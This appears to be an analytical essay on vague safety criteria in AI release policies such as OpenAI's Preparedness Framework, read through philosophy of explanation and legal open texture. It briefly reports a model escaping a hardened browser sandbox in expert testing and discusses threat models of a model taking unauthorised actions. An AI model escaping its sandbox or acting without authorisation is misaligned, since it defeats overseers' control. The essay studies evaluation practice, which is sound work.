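# Underspecified safety criteria and their case-by-case interpretation in AI evaluation

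## What it means for a safety criterion to be underspecified

A safety criterion specifies what an AI system must satisfy, or must not reach, to count as safe enough for a step such as release. Developers include these criteria in company policies, lawmakers include them in statutes, and evaluators test systems against them. Many depend on words like "sufficient", "meaningful" or "material" that have no agreed cut-off. A criterion is underspecified when its wording leaves open whether some systems meet it, even for a reader who knows every relevant fact about those systems. Someone then has to interpret the criterion for each system, and that interpretation can determine whether a company releases a model.

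One such criterion is in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI may release a model that reaches a "High" level of certain dangerous capabilities only with safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the associated risk of severe harm. A footnote defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars, but the framework doesn't define "sufficiently". Releasing a model that can coach a beginner through making a pathogen, with no safeguards, would surely fail the criterion, but the text gives limited guidance on less extreme cases. The Safety Advisory Group, a body of OpenAI leaders, weighs the model's capabilities, the routes to harm, the evidence that the safeguards work, and the risk that other companies' models already pose. It can recommend release if it is "confident" that the safeguards suffice.

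An appendix lists claims that could support that confidence, such as that users cannot get the dangerous capability out of the model, or that monitors catch misuse in time. But the appendix uses the same sort of word. Staff must show that the claims "sufficiently" address every plausible known route to harm, and monitors must act before misuse reaches an "unacceptable scale". Staff do choose a measure and a numerical efficacy threshold for each safeguard, but they choose them separately for each deployment.

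*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's announcement of the policy, promised "stronger requirements" for what sufficiently minimising risk means in practice. But *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique in the newsletter AI Lab Watch, objected that the High standard "doesn't really say anything", because sufficiently minimising the risk would be enough for any dangerous capability. It also objected that OpenAI did not say what level of assurance it would require.

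In September 2026 the company applied the phrase to GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model at the time. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. This result, along with other tests and new monitoring, persuaded the company that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. That judgment may well have been right, but a reader cannot tell from the Framework alone whether an 80% refusal rate would have been a fail.

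### Where criteria appear, and how much they fix in advance

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is a safety framework, a developer's published policy that names dangerous capability levels and the safeguards each requires. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) describes such policies as voluntary self-governance. It found nothing in OpenAI's version that obliges the company to evaluate any risk, and it points out that the chief executive may overrule the Safety Advisory Group. These objections concern whether the policy binds OpenAI, which is a separate issue from underspecification, because a criterion can be exact or underspecified whether or not the company is bound to follow it.

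A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model, covering the model's tests, safeguards and determinations. A determination is the recorded decision that a system does or does not meet a criterion. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) opens with the determination that Astra is the company's first model at the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability, the level above "High". Outsiders learn how a developer has interpreted its criteria largely from these cards. OpenAI's fuller Capabilities Report and Safeguards Report go to its Safety Advisory Group, and the company reserves the right to summarise or redact what it makes public.

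Lawyers distinguish between rules and standards. A rule is a criterion whose drafters have fixed most of its content before anyone judges a case, such as a speed limit. A standard is a criterion whose content people mostly settle when they judge a case, such as the duty to drive with reasonable care. (Technical standards, the documents that engineering bodies publish, are different.) Economists of law have compared the drawbacks of each form at length. In AI policy, the closest thing to a pure rule is a compute threshold, a limit on the amount of computation used to train a model. Anyone who knows how much computation was used can apply it. "Sufficiently minimize" is a standard because people mostly decide what counts as sufficient when they judge a case.

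Publishing a standard in advance does not by itself make it a rule. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, argues in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) for setting thresholds before development starts, because without them decisions about safety measures "may become more ad hoc". That is plausible, but a threshold that contains the word "significant" still leaves much of its meaning to be decided later.

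Most real criteria combine rules and standards. Anthropic's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as it stood in May 2025, specified attackers with basic science backgrounds, funding, up to a year of time and no specialist expertise at the start, and it compared them with people who had the online resources of 2023. Those details are fairly rule-like, but a model crosses the threshold if it can "significantly assist" such people, which is a standard.

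### Four kinds of openness

A safety criterion can leave a verdict open because its wording is vague, ambiguous, or general, or because people disagree about the value behind a word. These causes are worth distinguishing because a fix for one often doesn't help with another.

A vague word has borderline cases. If a model raises the share of beginners who complete a risky laboratory protocol from 10% to 14%, people who know both percentages can still be unsure whether it "significantly" assisted the beginners. The same problem appears in the biological weapons thresholds set by members of the Frontier Model Forum. Nearly all of them concern uplift, meaning how much a model improves a person's ability to do a harmful task compared with other available tools. The Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) says that all thresholds call the relevant uplift "significant", "meaningful" or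 "material", so developers "must still exercise judgment" about how much is acceptable, and that this subjectivity may make safety benchmarks hard to compare across companies. The phrase "all thresholds" slightly overstates the Forum's own evidence, since the passages it quotes from Meta refer to "sufficient" capabilities and to actors who can "consistently" carry out protocols, though those words are no more precise.

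(The Forum's own name for the problem is "ambiguity". In the stricter usage of philosophers of language, what it describes is vagueness.)

Measurement alone does not settle borderline cases. Amazon's threshold refers to "material uplift", which the company plans to assess through uplift studies, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). These studies are controlled trials that compare people who have the model with people who do not. Even a flawless trial would yield a difference between the two groups, and someone would still have to decide whether that difference is material.

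An ambiguous phrase has two or more distinct readings, each of which may be precise. For example, a threshold for "automating" attacks on well-defended targets could concern the model in a novice's hands or in an expert's. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) raises this question about the industry's thresholds generally, as well as the question of whether they concern a model's raw capability or its capability in a particular environment. Two testers who pick different readings could run different experiments and both be faithful to the text.

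A phrase can also be both ambiguous and vague. OpenAI's biological threshold concerns help that enables "novice" actors to create known threats, and the AI Lab Watch critic could not tell whether that meant 0.01% of novices or 100% of them. The phrase is ambiguous because it could mean "at least one novice" or "novices in general", and the second reading is vague because it doesn't specify how many novices would be enough.

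Generality is less obvious, because a general word can be clear and still cover systems that have little in common. OpenAI asks for sufficient safeguards both for a chatbot on its own servers and for a model whose weights it releases. It can ban an abusive account on its own servers, but a ban doesn't stop someone who has downloaded the weights. OpenAI's policy also covers agents that only its own staff use, and existing models that it fine-tunes further. Whoever applies the policy has to work out what counts as sufficient safeguards in each setting.

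Finally, people may agree on the facts and on what a word refers to but disagree about the value behind it. For example, two reviewers may accept the same estimate of a hacking model's misuse risk, but one finds the risk "acceptable" because the model also helps defenders, and the other disagrees. Such disagreements can be less obvious when they are about what to compare a risk with. OpenAI allows itself to lower its safeguards if another developer has released a comparably dangerous model without comparable protection, provided that this does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, OpenAI publicly admits the change, and it stays more protective than the other developer. People who think of safety as the difference one company makes to the world will find this reasonable, but those who think there is a level of danger no company should add to will not. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled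 Cyber Threats* warns that comparing new models with earlier AI systems can gradually normalise intolerable risks.

A numerical cut-off resolves only the vagueness in a criterion. If developers agreed that 20 percentage points of uplift was "significant", that would settle the argument over 14%, but they would still have to specify whose success they were counting and whether the same threshold should apply to a hosted chatbot and a model with public weights. Anyone who thought 5 points was already too many would still disagree with the threshold.

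### From the harm to the safeguard

To apply a criterion, evaluators start with a harm and a threat model, choose a capability level, test for it with a proxy evaluation, read the score, add expert judgement, and reach a verdict, which triggers a required safeguard. OpenAI's decision on Astra's hacking ability involved all of these steps, and each one required interpretation.

Even the definition of severe harm is less precise than it looks. OpenAI defines it as death or grave injury to "thousands" of people or "hundreds of billions" of dollars in damage. In their abstract, Coggins and colleagues summarise this as more than 1,000 deaths or more than $100 billion in damages, which omits grave injury and replaces OpenAI's plurals with exact cut-offs. The definition also affects what is measured. OpenAI moved persuasion out of the Framework in 2025, saying that its risks did not fit the criteria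 for severe harm.

A threat model describes who could cause the harm with the system's help, and how. For Astra, OpenAI considered both malicious users and the model itself taking unauthorised actions. If the threat model omits a kind of attacker, no later test will cover that attacker, however precise the test is.

OpenAI next defines the capability level that would make the threat real. A model reaches the Critical cyber level if, without human intervention, it can find zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's makers) of every severity and turn them into working exploits across "many hardened real-world critical systems". It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. This definition is much more concrete than "sufficiently minimize", but "many", "hardened", "critical" and "novel" are still open to interpretation.

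Developers cannot test that capability by letting a model attack the world's critical systems, so they use a proxy evaluation, which measures something they can test and treats the result as evidence about the capability. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark of developing exploits from known vulnerabilities, but the threshold concerns unknown ones. OpenAI also worried about contamination, meaning that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did far better on that test than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two zero-days in the process. How strongly either result predicts performance against "many hardened real-world critical systems" is a matter of interpretation.

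OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests beforehand, which is the most rule-like part of the process. If a model stays below them, the Safety Advisory Group "may" conclude that it lacks the capability, but the score does not bind the group. Because better tools or prompts may later get more out of the same model, OpenAI treats any one round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do. It promises to take this into account but gives no margin, as the AI Lab Watch critic pointed out.

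Expert judgement fills part of the gap between score and threshold. OpenAI reports that in expert-led tests, Astra broke out of a hardened browser's sandbox and ran commands on the host machine, and found flaws in a hardened operating system that let an ordinary user gain full control. These results are much closer to the threshold than a benchmark score is, but it is unclear whether a browser and an operating system count as "many" systems. OpenAI judged the evidence as a whole and concluded that Astra met the threshold. A stricter reader could have asked for more targets, and more test results of the same kind would not settle which interpretation of "many" is correct.

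The determination also has to deal with a lack of evidence. Three and a half weeks earlier, OpenAI had announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) only that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level. More testing could resolve that doubt, and OpenAI was satisfied that it did. Underspecification is the uncertainty that would remain after all the testing. In practice the two get confused, because "we are not sure it crossed the line" can mean either that there is too little evidence or that the criterion is unclear. The Framework gives the final decision to the chief executive or a delegate, who may act without the advisory group, though the board can reverse it.

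The last step is to apply the safeguard that the determination triggers, and the instructions for this step also need interpretation. For a High cyber capability, OpenAI requires protection against a misaligned model before large-scale internal use, but the neighbouring description of the risk refers to that capability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. The requirement could therefore apply to every model with a High cyber capability, or only to those that also have long-range autonomy. The AI Lab Watch critic noticed this ambiguity in 2025, well before it became central to a dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. For a Critical capability, the instruction is to "halt further development" until the company has specified adequate safeguards. With Astra, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls, and held back certain larger runs for longer.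 Someone has to decide whether smaller runs count as "further development". By mid-August the company was rewriting the whole document, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

The people who write a criterion may also choose the tests, weigh the results and settle what the words mean. People disagree about whether a criterion interpreted system by system still limits the verdicts its writers can reach, and about what would make it do so if it doesn't. One view, from the philosophy of explanation, is that we learn nothing about a system from a criterion that its users can fit to any result. Lawyers, who are used to open wording, reply that past decisions can give it meaning as long as they constrain later ones. Another view, from the design of standards, is that developers should fix rules and numbers before they see the results. Measurement theorists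 think the problem starts earlier, with concepts such as uplift, which developers must define before any test can count as measuring them.

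## The view that a criterion which can fit any result says nothing

A developer releasing a model may say that the model's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. If the developer would have said the same about a model with much weaker safeguards, outsiders learn very little from the statement. Philosophers made a similar complaint about historians in the mid-twentieth century, while debating whether historians rely on general laws to explain events. The laws that anyone could produce seemed either so loose that nothing could count against them or so detailed that they applied to only one event.

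### Hempel's account of explanation

The dispute goes back to *The Function of General Laws in History* (1942), an article by the philosopher of science Carl Hempel. Hempel thought all scientific explanations have the same structure. *Hempel after 70 years* (2012) describes this structure as deriving the event being explained from one or more general laws and one or more statements of fact. In his history of the subject, the philosopher Wesley Salmon traces much of the debate about laws in history to Hempel's article.

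Hempel's example was a car radiator that cracks overnight. The car stood in the street all night with its iron radiator full of water and the lid screwed on tightly, and the temperature fell from 39°F to 25°F. The laws are that water freezes below 32°F at normal pressure, and that the pressure of water in a closed space rises as it cools towards freezing and rises again when it freezes. Together with the pressure at which the radiator bursts, these facts and laws imply that the radiator cracked.

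The laws can explain the crack because they rule out some outcomes. If a mechanic found a full, sealed radiator of the same strength intact the next morning, at least one of the laws or stated facts would have to be wrong. Hempel made this part of his definition of a general law, which had to be "capable of being confirmed or disconfirmed by suitable empirical findings".

Historians rarely state laws, so Hempel and his followers held that historians use laws implicitly. On this view, a historian who says that drought and sandstorms drove farmers from the Dust Bowl to California is relying on something like "populations tend to migrate to regions which offer better living conditions".

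### A law loose enough for any king, or tight enough for one

William Dray examined these implicit laws in *The Doctrine of Implicit Law*, a chapter of his *Laws and Explanation in History* (1957). He borrowed an example from Patrick Gardiner, a defender of Hempel's approach, to ask which law a historian uses when writing that Louis XIV died unpopular because his policies harmed French national interests.

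An obvious candidate for the law is that rulers who harm their subjects' interests become unpopular. But some harmful rulers have stayed popular, so the historian can reject this law and still keep the explanation. Hempel's defender can then look for a more general law that is harder to deny. Dray noticed Hempel doing this with the Dust Bowl. No historian would agree that farmers always leave dry land when damper land is available, so Hempel used a more general law about populations and better living conditions.

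A more general law is safer, but Dray pointed out that the more general a law becomes, the harder it is to think of anything it would rule out. An obvious law can still rule out a great deal, as does the generalisation about what happens to a man who jumps off a 400-foot cliff. *Who's Afraid of the Big Bad Wolf?* (2021), an account of Dray's argument, grants that historians could reasonably leave trivial laws unstated, but adds that such laws hardly explain most of what historians want to explain.

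Hempel's defender can also weaken the law by adding "usually", though the historian may insist on "often" and then "sometimes". Dray doubted that even "whenever C, then usually E" explains why E happened on a particular occasion, because the same law would have "explained" just as well why E did not happen. Of Dray's points, this one applies most directly to safety criteria. If "sufficient" safeguards could equally have accompanied a decision to release a model or a decision to withhold it, calling them "sufficient" does not explain either decision.

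The other way out is to make the law more detailed. The historian explains that Louis became unpopular because of particular harmful policies, namely foreign wars, the persecution of religious minorities and a parasitic court. The defender writes those into the law. The historian objects that these policies might not have had the same effect if they had succeeded, if people had blamed someone else for them, or if the king had distracted the public with "bread and circuses". The defender adds those conditions too. Each addition makes the law harder to deny but reduces the number of rulers it applies to. The process tends towards "any ruler with policies and circumstances exactly like those of Louis XIV would become unpopular", which Dray called vacuous because the word "exactly" excludes every other king. Even if the process stops earlier, he thought, the result may well be a "law" with only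 a single case.

Interpreters of a safety criterion can keep adding reasons until the criterion fits their decision. Suppose reviewers pass a model that refuses 85% of dangerous requests, after failing an earlier model that refused 88%. Asked about the difference, they answer that the new model runs only on the company's servers. When it turns out that the earlier one did too, they add that the new model has better monitoring, then that its customers are mostly businesses, then that a competitor has already released something similar. All of this may be true and relevant, but the resulting reading of "sufficient" fits one model, and nobody can use it to predict what the reviewers will decide about the next.

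Dray was attacking the demand for a law, and he did not conclude that the historian had explained nothing. Historians defending an explanation add detail about the case and appeal to their opponent's judgement that unpopularity would result in such circumstances. Well-established laws linking each condition to unpopularity would not remove the need for judgement, because the historian would still have no rule for when the conditions are together sufficient. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is in the same position when it decides whether to recommend a release. Dray's argument gives no reason to think that the group's conclusion must be arbitrary, but it suggests that the conclusion does not come from the phrase "sufficiently minimize".

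### Sketches and truisms

Hempel had answered the charge of looseness before Dray made it. His 1942 article described most historical explanations as "explanation sketches", which vaguely indicate the relevant laws and conditions and need further research to fill them in. He later compared a causal claim of this sort to a note saying that treasure is hidden somewhere, which becomes more useful as the location is narrowed down.

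Hempel therefore tolerates vagueness if people can go on to reduce it. A developer could say the same about "sufficiently minimize", and OpenAI's 2025 announcement of stronger requirements for the phrase reads a little like a promise to fill in the sketch. Whether the phrase is a sketch or merely vague depends on whether anyone fills in the details and keeps them from one model to the next.

Hempel was less worried than Dray about laws with a single case. He agreed that "anyone exactly like Hitler, in exactly his circumstances, decides to invade Russia" explains nothing, because to be exactly like Hitler in all respects is to be Hitler, so the sentence just repeats that Hitler decided to invade. But a very specific law can be general in form and happen to have only one instance. This seems right, and it means that a reading of a safety criterion is suspect if it can't be stated without, in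 effect, naming a particular model, but not simply because only one model has ever met it.

In later work, Hempel separated harmless gaps in an explanation from serious ones. The explanation that butter melted because it was in a hot pan leaves out a law that everybody takes for granted, and Hempel called it elliptic in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation*. A partial explanation is worse because it accounts for less than it appears to. In his example, Freud found that he had written "Thursday, October 20th" under the correct date in September, and explained the slip by his wish that a patient due on 20 October would come sooner. Even if we grant the theory that slips express wishes, it follows only that Freud would make some slip expressing that wish, and many other slips would have expressed it too.

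Partial explanations are also easy to produce. As Hempel observed, any explanation of why something is F also explains why it is "F or G". Since everything that is G is also "F or G", the same explanation formally counts as a partial explanation of why the thing is G, even if F and G are unrelated.

Much of the evidence that developers offer for sufficiency is partial in Hempel's sense. Astra's refusal rate is higher than the earlier model's, which supports the conclusion that the safeguards improved, but the criterion requires that they improved enough. Hempel gives a similar example in which someone heats a copper rod while stretching it. Heating and stretching each explain why the rod got longer, but explaining why it got longer by a particular amount requires quantitative laws for their joint effect. Similarly, refusals, account bans and monitoring may each reduce misuse, and a reviewer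 can know this without knowing what risk remains when they operate together.

Michael Scriven defended loose generalisations more directly in *Truisms as the Grounds for Historical Explanations* (1959). If you knock a table while reaching for a dictionary and an open ink bottle spills over the carpet, you know why the carpet is stained. You couldn't state a true universal law linking the knock to the stain, only a truism, such as that an insecure bottle tends to fall over if you knock the table hard enough. Scriven held that the truism justifies the explanation but isn't part of it. You cite it if someone asks why you are entitled to the explanation, and it can be vague and still justify it. He added that a cave dweller could explain the stain with as much certainty as a physicist.

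Hempel replied that calling the knock the cause already implies that knocks of that kind, in circumstances of that kind, generally have such effects. He also doubted the cave dweller's certainty. Someone who assumes that any opaque liquid will stain any cloth will be wrong about mercury and about ink on specially treated fabric.

Scriven's defence only partly applies to safety criteria. "A model that coaches beginners through making a pathogen needs strong safeguards" is a truism, and it can support a refusal to release such a model without them. But people trust the ink explanation partly because they have seen many spills. Reviewers have much less reason to trust their sense of what normally happens when a model that can carry out novel cyberattacks is released, because nobody has seen many such releases.

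### Laws with exceptions

The same problem occurs in physics. Nancy Cartwright argued in *How the Laws of Physics Lie* (1983) that even basic physical laws involve a trade-off between explanatory power and truth. According to the law of gravitation, two bodies attract each other with a force that depends on their masses and the distance between them. As a description of the force that actually acts between bodies, this is false whenever they are electrically charged. We can make it true by adding "if no forces other than gravity are at work", but then it covers very few of the situations we wanted it to explain.

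Lewis Creary, in a 1981 reply to Cartwright's earlier papers, said that the law of gravitation describes what gravity contributes, and that physicists then add up the contributions. That is a plausible account of forces, which physicists can add as vectors. Many safety criteria could sensibly be read the same way, with strong monitoring always counting in favour of release and public weights always counting against it. But reviewers have no comparable rule for adding monitoring to refusals.

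Cartwright gave an example of what happens without such a rule. She planted camellias in composted manure that was rich but still warm. She knew that camellias grow well in rich soil and that heat harms their roots, so she did not know what to expect. When many of the plants died, she concluded that the heat had killed them. No law covered the combination of rich soil and heat, but she thought her explanation was correct, and it may well have been. If the plants had flourished, though, she could have credited the rich soil. An outsider who heard only her explanation would need other evidence, such as the state of the roots, to tell whether she had found the cause or picked whichever generalisation fitted the result.

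Philosophers usually put the general problem as a dilemma about laws that hold "other things being equal", or *ceteris paribus*. The claim that a rise in price reduces demand is false as it stands, because demand sometimes rises with price. Adding "other things being equal" may only turn it into "a rise in price reduces demand, except when it doesn't", which is true but uninformative. The corresponding objection to a safety criterion is that a precise version will give the wrong verdict on some systems, while one with an escape clause such as "taking all relevant factors into account" will permit any verdict.

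One response is that people often understand open-ended exceptions. Lange (2002) considers the claim that only aristocrats were commissioned officers in the eighteenth-century British navy, unless the man was an aristocrat's protégé, fraud was involved, he had distinguished himself by gallantry as an ordinary sailor, "or something like that". The list is incomplete, but we can still tell that a dozen commoners who got their commissions with no patron, fraud or act of bravery would refute the claim. Lange credits this idea to Scriven, among others. The examples show readers what kind of exception the author has in mind, so they can recognise a new one. Readers don't get this help from "other things being equal" or "sufficiently" alone.

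### A test for exceptions

Paul Pietroski and Georges Rey's *When Other Things Aren't Equal* (1995) proposes a general test for when an exception to a law is legitimate. Roughly, a law of the form "other things being equal, Fs are G" is not empty if, whenever an F fails to be G, some independent factor explains the failure. A factor is independent if it also explains something else. For example, a real gas departs from the pressure that the ideal gas law predicts, partly because its molecules attract one another electrically. This exception is legitimate because electrical attraction also explains many other things. If a psychic blames "negative energy" for failing in front of sceptics, and negative energy has no known effect except making psychics fail, the explanation does not pass the test.

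We can adapt this into a test for ad hoc readings. Suppose a developer has been treating "sufficient" as a refusal rate of at least 90%, and it now passes a model that scores 84% on the grounds that only vetted customers will have access. The reading is ad hoc if vetting has changed nothing except this verdict. If vetting is a real safeguard, it should have effects that people can check, such as fewer attempts at misuse. It should also affect the developer's other decisions. The developer should be ready to pass another model with the same refusal rate and the same vetting, and to reconsider this one if it later opens access to everyone.

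Pietroski and Rey asked only whether a factor explains something else. The requirement that it affect other decisions is an addition, justified by an objection that John Earman and John Roberts raised in *Ceteris Paribus, There Is No Problem of Provisos* (1999). They considered the absurd law that, other things being equal, spherical bodies conduct electricity. A wooden ball doesn't conduct electricity, but the structure of wood explains why, along with many other facts about wood. This exception is therefore legitimate by Pietroski and Rey's standard, as is every other exception, so their test doesn't rule out the law.

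The objection is just as serious for safety criteria. Every model has some real feature that sets it apart from the last one, and most of those features have several effects, so a developer who wants to pass a model can usually find a feature that supports passing it. The factual half of the test catches made-up reasons but misses true ones that are used selectively. To catch those, someone has to check whether the developer also counted the feature in cases where it supported a verdict the developer didn't want.

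### Chapter headings

In medical ethics, Danner Clouser and Bernard Gert made a closely related criticism in *A Critique of Principlism* (1990). They objected to settling moral problems in medicine by appeal to four principles: respect for autonomy, beneficence (doing good), nonmaleficence (not doing harm) and justice. Tom Beauchamp and James Childress had made these famous in their textbook *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*. Clouser and Gert argued that the principles don't guide action as moral rules do. They work more like chapter headings, each collecting considerations worth remembering. For instance, a doctor can use the principle of justice as a reminder to think about who gets what, but not to work out which distribution is just. When two principles conflict, nothing in the list determines which should prevail. Doctors who believe they have applied a principle have in fact relied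 on some other view about what to do, which they may never have stated or examined.

Clouser and Gert were discussing what people should do next, whereas Dray was discussing accounts of past events, so their argument applies fairly directly to safety criteria. In OpenAI's framework, an appendix lists claims that could support confidence in a safeguard. A reviewer who works through the list will probably notice problems they would otherwise miss. But since the claims must "sufficiently" address the routes to harm, the reviewer can't determine from the list when a safeguard is good enough.

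Defenders of the four principles answered that nobody should apply them without first making them more specific. Henry Richardson proposed in 1990 that people should "specify" a norm by adding clauses about who, when, how and for what purpose, and Beauchamp and Childress took up the idea in later editions. "Respect autonomy" might become "do not operate on competent adults without their informed consent". Specification produces rules that exclude some actions, but it does not by itself show that one specification is better than another. Clouser and Gert's objection still applies to a hospital that specifies the principle differently for each patient.

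### Three systems and eight patterns of verdicts

The charge that a criterion can fit any result is easier to assess if we count the possible results. Suppose a developer tests three hosted models that differ only in how often they refuse dangerous requests. Model A refuses 92% of them, model B 85% and model C 78%. Each model either passes or fails, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 patterns of verdicts. The table shows which patterns are possible under three readings of "sufficient".

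| A (92%) | B (85%) | C (78%) | Cut-off fixed at 90% | One cut-off for all, value unknown | Cut-off chosen for each model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pass | pass | pass | no | yes | yes |
| pass | pass | fail | no | yes | yes |
| pass | fail | pass | no | no | yes |
| pass | fail | fail | yes | yes | yes |
| fail | pass | pass | no | no | yes |
| fail | pass | fail | no | no | yes |
| fail | fail | pass | no | no | yes |
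| fail | fail | fail | no | yes | yes |

Under a fixed reading, only one pattern of verdicts is possible, so anyone who knows the scores can work out the verdicts. Critics have in mind the case where the reading is chosen separately for each model. All eight patterns are then possible, and knowing the scores doesn't help anyone predict the verdicts.

In the middle case, the developer applies the same cut-off to every model but has not told anybody what it is. An outsider can't predict whether B will pass, but knows that B won't pass if A fails, and that C won't pass if B fails. This leaves four possible patterns of passes and failures. The constraint gets stronger as the number of models grows. With *n* models that all have different scores, there are 2ⁿ patterns, of which a single unknown cut-off permits only *n* + 1. For ten models, that is 11 patterns out of 1,024. So a badly underspecified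 criterion can still rule out almost all patterns when there are many models, provided that its interpreters read it the same way each time.

Real criteria involve more than one factor, which weakens the constraint considerably. Suppose A still has the highest refusal rate, but B has the best monitoring and C has the strictest limits on who can use it. Reviewers who give each factor a weight, add up the results and apply one cut-off to all three models can reach any of the eight patterns, depending on the weights and the cut-off. For example, A does best if refusals matter most, and C does best if access does. An outsider who sees only the verdicts can't tell whether the reviewers used one set of weights throughout or chose weights to produce the verdicts they wanted.

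Some comparisons remain informative even then. A fourth model, D, might be at least as good as B on refusals, monitoring and access, yet fail where B passes. If each factor can only count in a model's favour, no set of weights can explain both verdicts. The reviewers must have changed their reading, made a mistake or relied on another factor on which D is worse. They can always name another factor, as Dray's historian could, but we can then ask whether they gave it any weight in the other three cases.

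### How far the analogy with laws holds

The critique applies only partly to safety criteria, because they serve a different purpose from scientific laws. People use a law to describe and explain events, whereas they use a criterion to decide what to do and later to justify what they did.

The "false" half of the false-or-empty dilemma does not apply directly to safety criteria. If a metal fails to expand when heated, the law that metals expand when heated is wrong, but if a model fails a safety criterion, the criterion need not be at fault, since its purpose is to find such models. A criterion can still be a bad one, for instance if a 90% cut-off blocks a harmless model or lets through a dangerous one. But a developer can knowingly accept a few bad verdicts in exchange for predictability, whereas a false law stays false however convenient it is. The case for exact criteria is therefore better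 than the case for exact laws of history.

The objection that such criteria are empty applies only partly to guidance. A criterion that permits every verdict can still affect how people reach one. "Sufficiently minimize" requires staff to look at the safeguards and record why they thought them adequate. Clouser and Gert allowed that a checklist has this sort of value. But such a criterion can't settle a disagreement between two people who have both looked carefully.

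Whether a criterion is empty matters most when a developer cites it to people outside the company. Someone who hears that a model passed should become more confident that it is safe only to the extent that safe models are more likely to pass than unsafe ones. If reviewers pass 95% of safe models and 20% of unsafe ones, a person who thought a model was 50% likely to be safe should raise that to about 83% on learning that it passed. If reviewers pass every model, a pass should not change anyone's estimate. These pass rates don't depend on the criterion's wording alone, since a careful committee might sort models very well with a vague criterion, and a careless one might sort them badly with an exact but irrelevant test.

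A criterion that can fit any result can therefore still be informative, because the eight patterns show what the wording allows its interpreters to do, which may differ from what they will do. The looser the wording, the more an outsider has to know about the interpreters before a pass can count as evidence. But developers usually publish more about their criteria than about the habits of the people who apply them.

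Dray's remarks about consistency apply to AI evaluation with almost no change. He thought that historians who claim to have explained Louis's unpopularity commit themselves to reasoning the same way about any similar case, even if they doubt that one will ever occur. To make that commitment definite, they have to state their reasons in general terms. "Attacks on the Jansenists" (a Catholic movement that Louis suppressed) gives no help with other kings until the historian adds that the Jansenists mattered because they were a religious group. Similarly, "this model has our new monitoring system" becomes a reason that others can use once the developer says what about the monitoring reduces the risk, and by how much. The developer has then accepted that a second model with equally good monitoring deserves the same credit, and that a model without it does not. Historians who contradict themselves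 can expect other historians to point it out. Whether anyone can do the same for a developer depends on whether it publishes its reasons and whether its earlier decisions constrain its later ones.

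## The view that decided cases give an open criterion its meaning

Judges have applied words like "reasonable" for centuries without defining them completely. Lawyers can still often predict how a court will rule, because they know how courts decided earlier cases. Some people think safety criteria can work the same way. A phrase like "sufficiently minimize" may mean little when a developer first publishes it, but each decision to release or withhold a model can add to its meaning, as long as later decisions have to be consistent with earlier ones. Defenders of this view also doubt that anyone could write a complete definition in advance, or that trying to write one would lead to good decisions.

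### Words that nobody can define completely

The philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the idea of "open texture" in a 1945 paper about whether we can conclusively verify statements about the world. Suppose you say there is a cat next door, and you can check by looking at it, stroking it and hearing it purr. If the animal later grew to a gigantic size, or came back to life after dying, would you call it a new species, or a cat with extraordinary properties? According to *Open Texture and Analyticity*, the example shows that our use of the word so far doesn't settle the answer. Waismann thought that most empirical concepts, though not all, have this feature. Zeifert quotes him in *Rethinking Hart* as saying that we can't completely foresee the conditions in which we will use our words.

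Open texture differs from vagueness. The word "cat" is open-textured, yet hardly anyone hesitates over which animals are cats. Waismann saw open texture as the possibility of vagueness, and *The "open texture" of language, vagueness, and context principle* concludes that more accurate rules can remedy vagueness but not open texture. According to *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument* (2023), this is because our definitions are incomplete, as are the descriptions they depend on, since we can always discover something about a thing that we hadn't thought to mention.

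A safety criterion with a numerical cut-off can still be unclear when applied to a system its drafters didn't have in mind. Suppose a developer requires its models to refuse at least 90% of dangerous requests. That is precise enough for a chatbot. But if the developer later builds an agent that works alone for a week, the agent may do something dangerous that nobody requested, and the developer has to decide what the criterion means for that agent.

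*Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* criticises Waismann for apparently assuming that people can draw a concept's boundaries only by defining it. If that criticism is right, it supports the argument for precedent, because people could also draw boundaries by deciding individual cases.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart brought these ideas into law. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), he imagined a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly excludes cars, but it is unclear whether it excludes bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart held that a general word has a core of clear cases and a "penumbra" of debatable ones, and that judges have to use more than the word's meaning to decide the debatable ones.

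Hart later gave two reasons why drafters can't remove the penumbra of unclear cases in advance: our "relative ignorance of fact" and our "relative indeterminacy of aim". *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) applies both to AI. The second is easier to overlook. People who ban vehicles from a park have decided that they prefer peace and quiet to cars, but they may never have considered whether they also prefer it to children's pleasure in driving electric toy cars. When someone arrives with a toy car, they can think about the conflict and settle it, which makes their aim more definite. If they had tried to settle it when they drafted the rule, they would have been guessing about a conflict they had hardly imagined.

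This seems to me the best argument for leaving safety criteria open.

A developer that fixes every threshold years ahead has to weigh the benefits against the dangers of systems it knows little about. If it waits, it can make that decision using test results from a real system.

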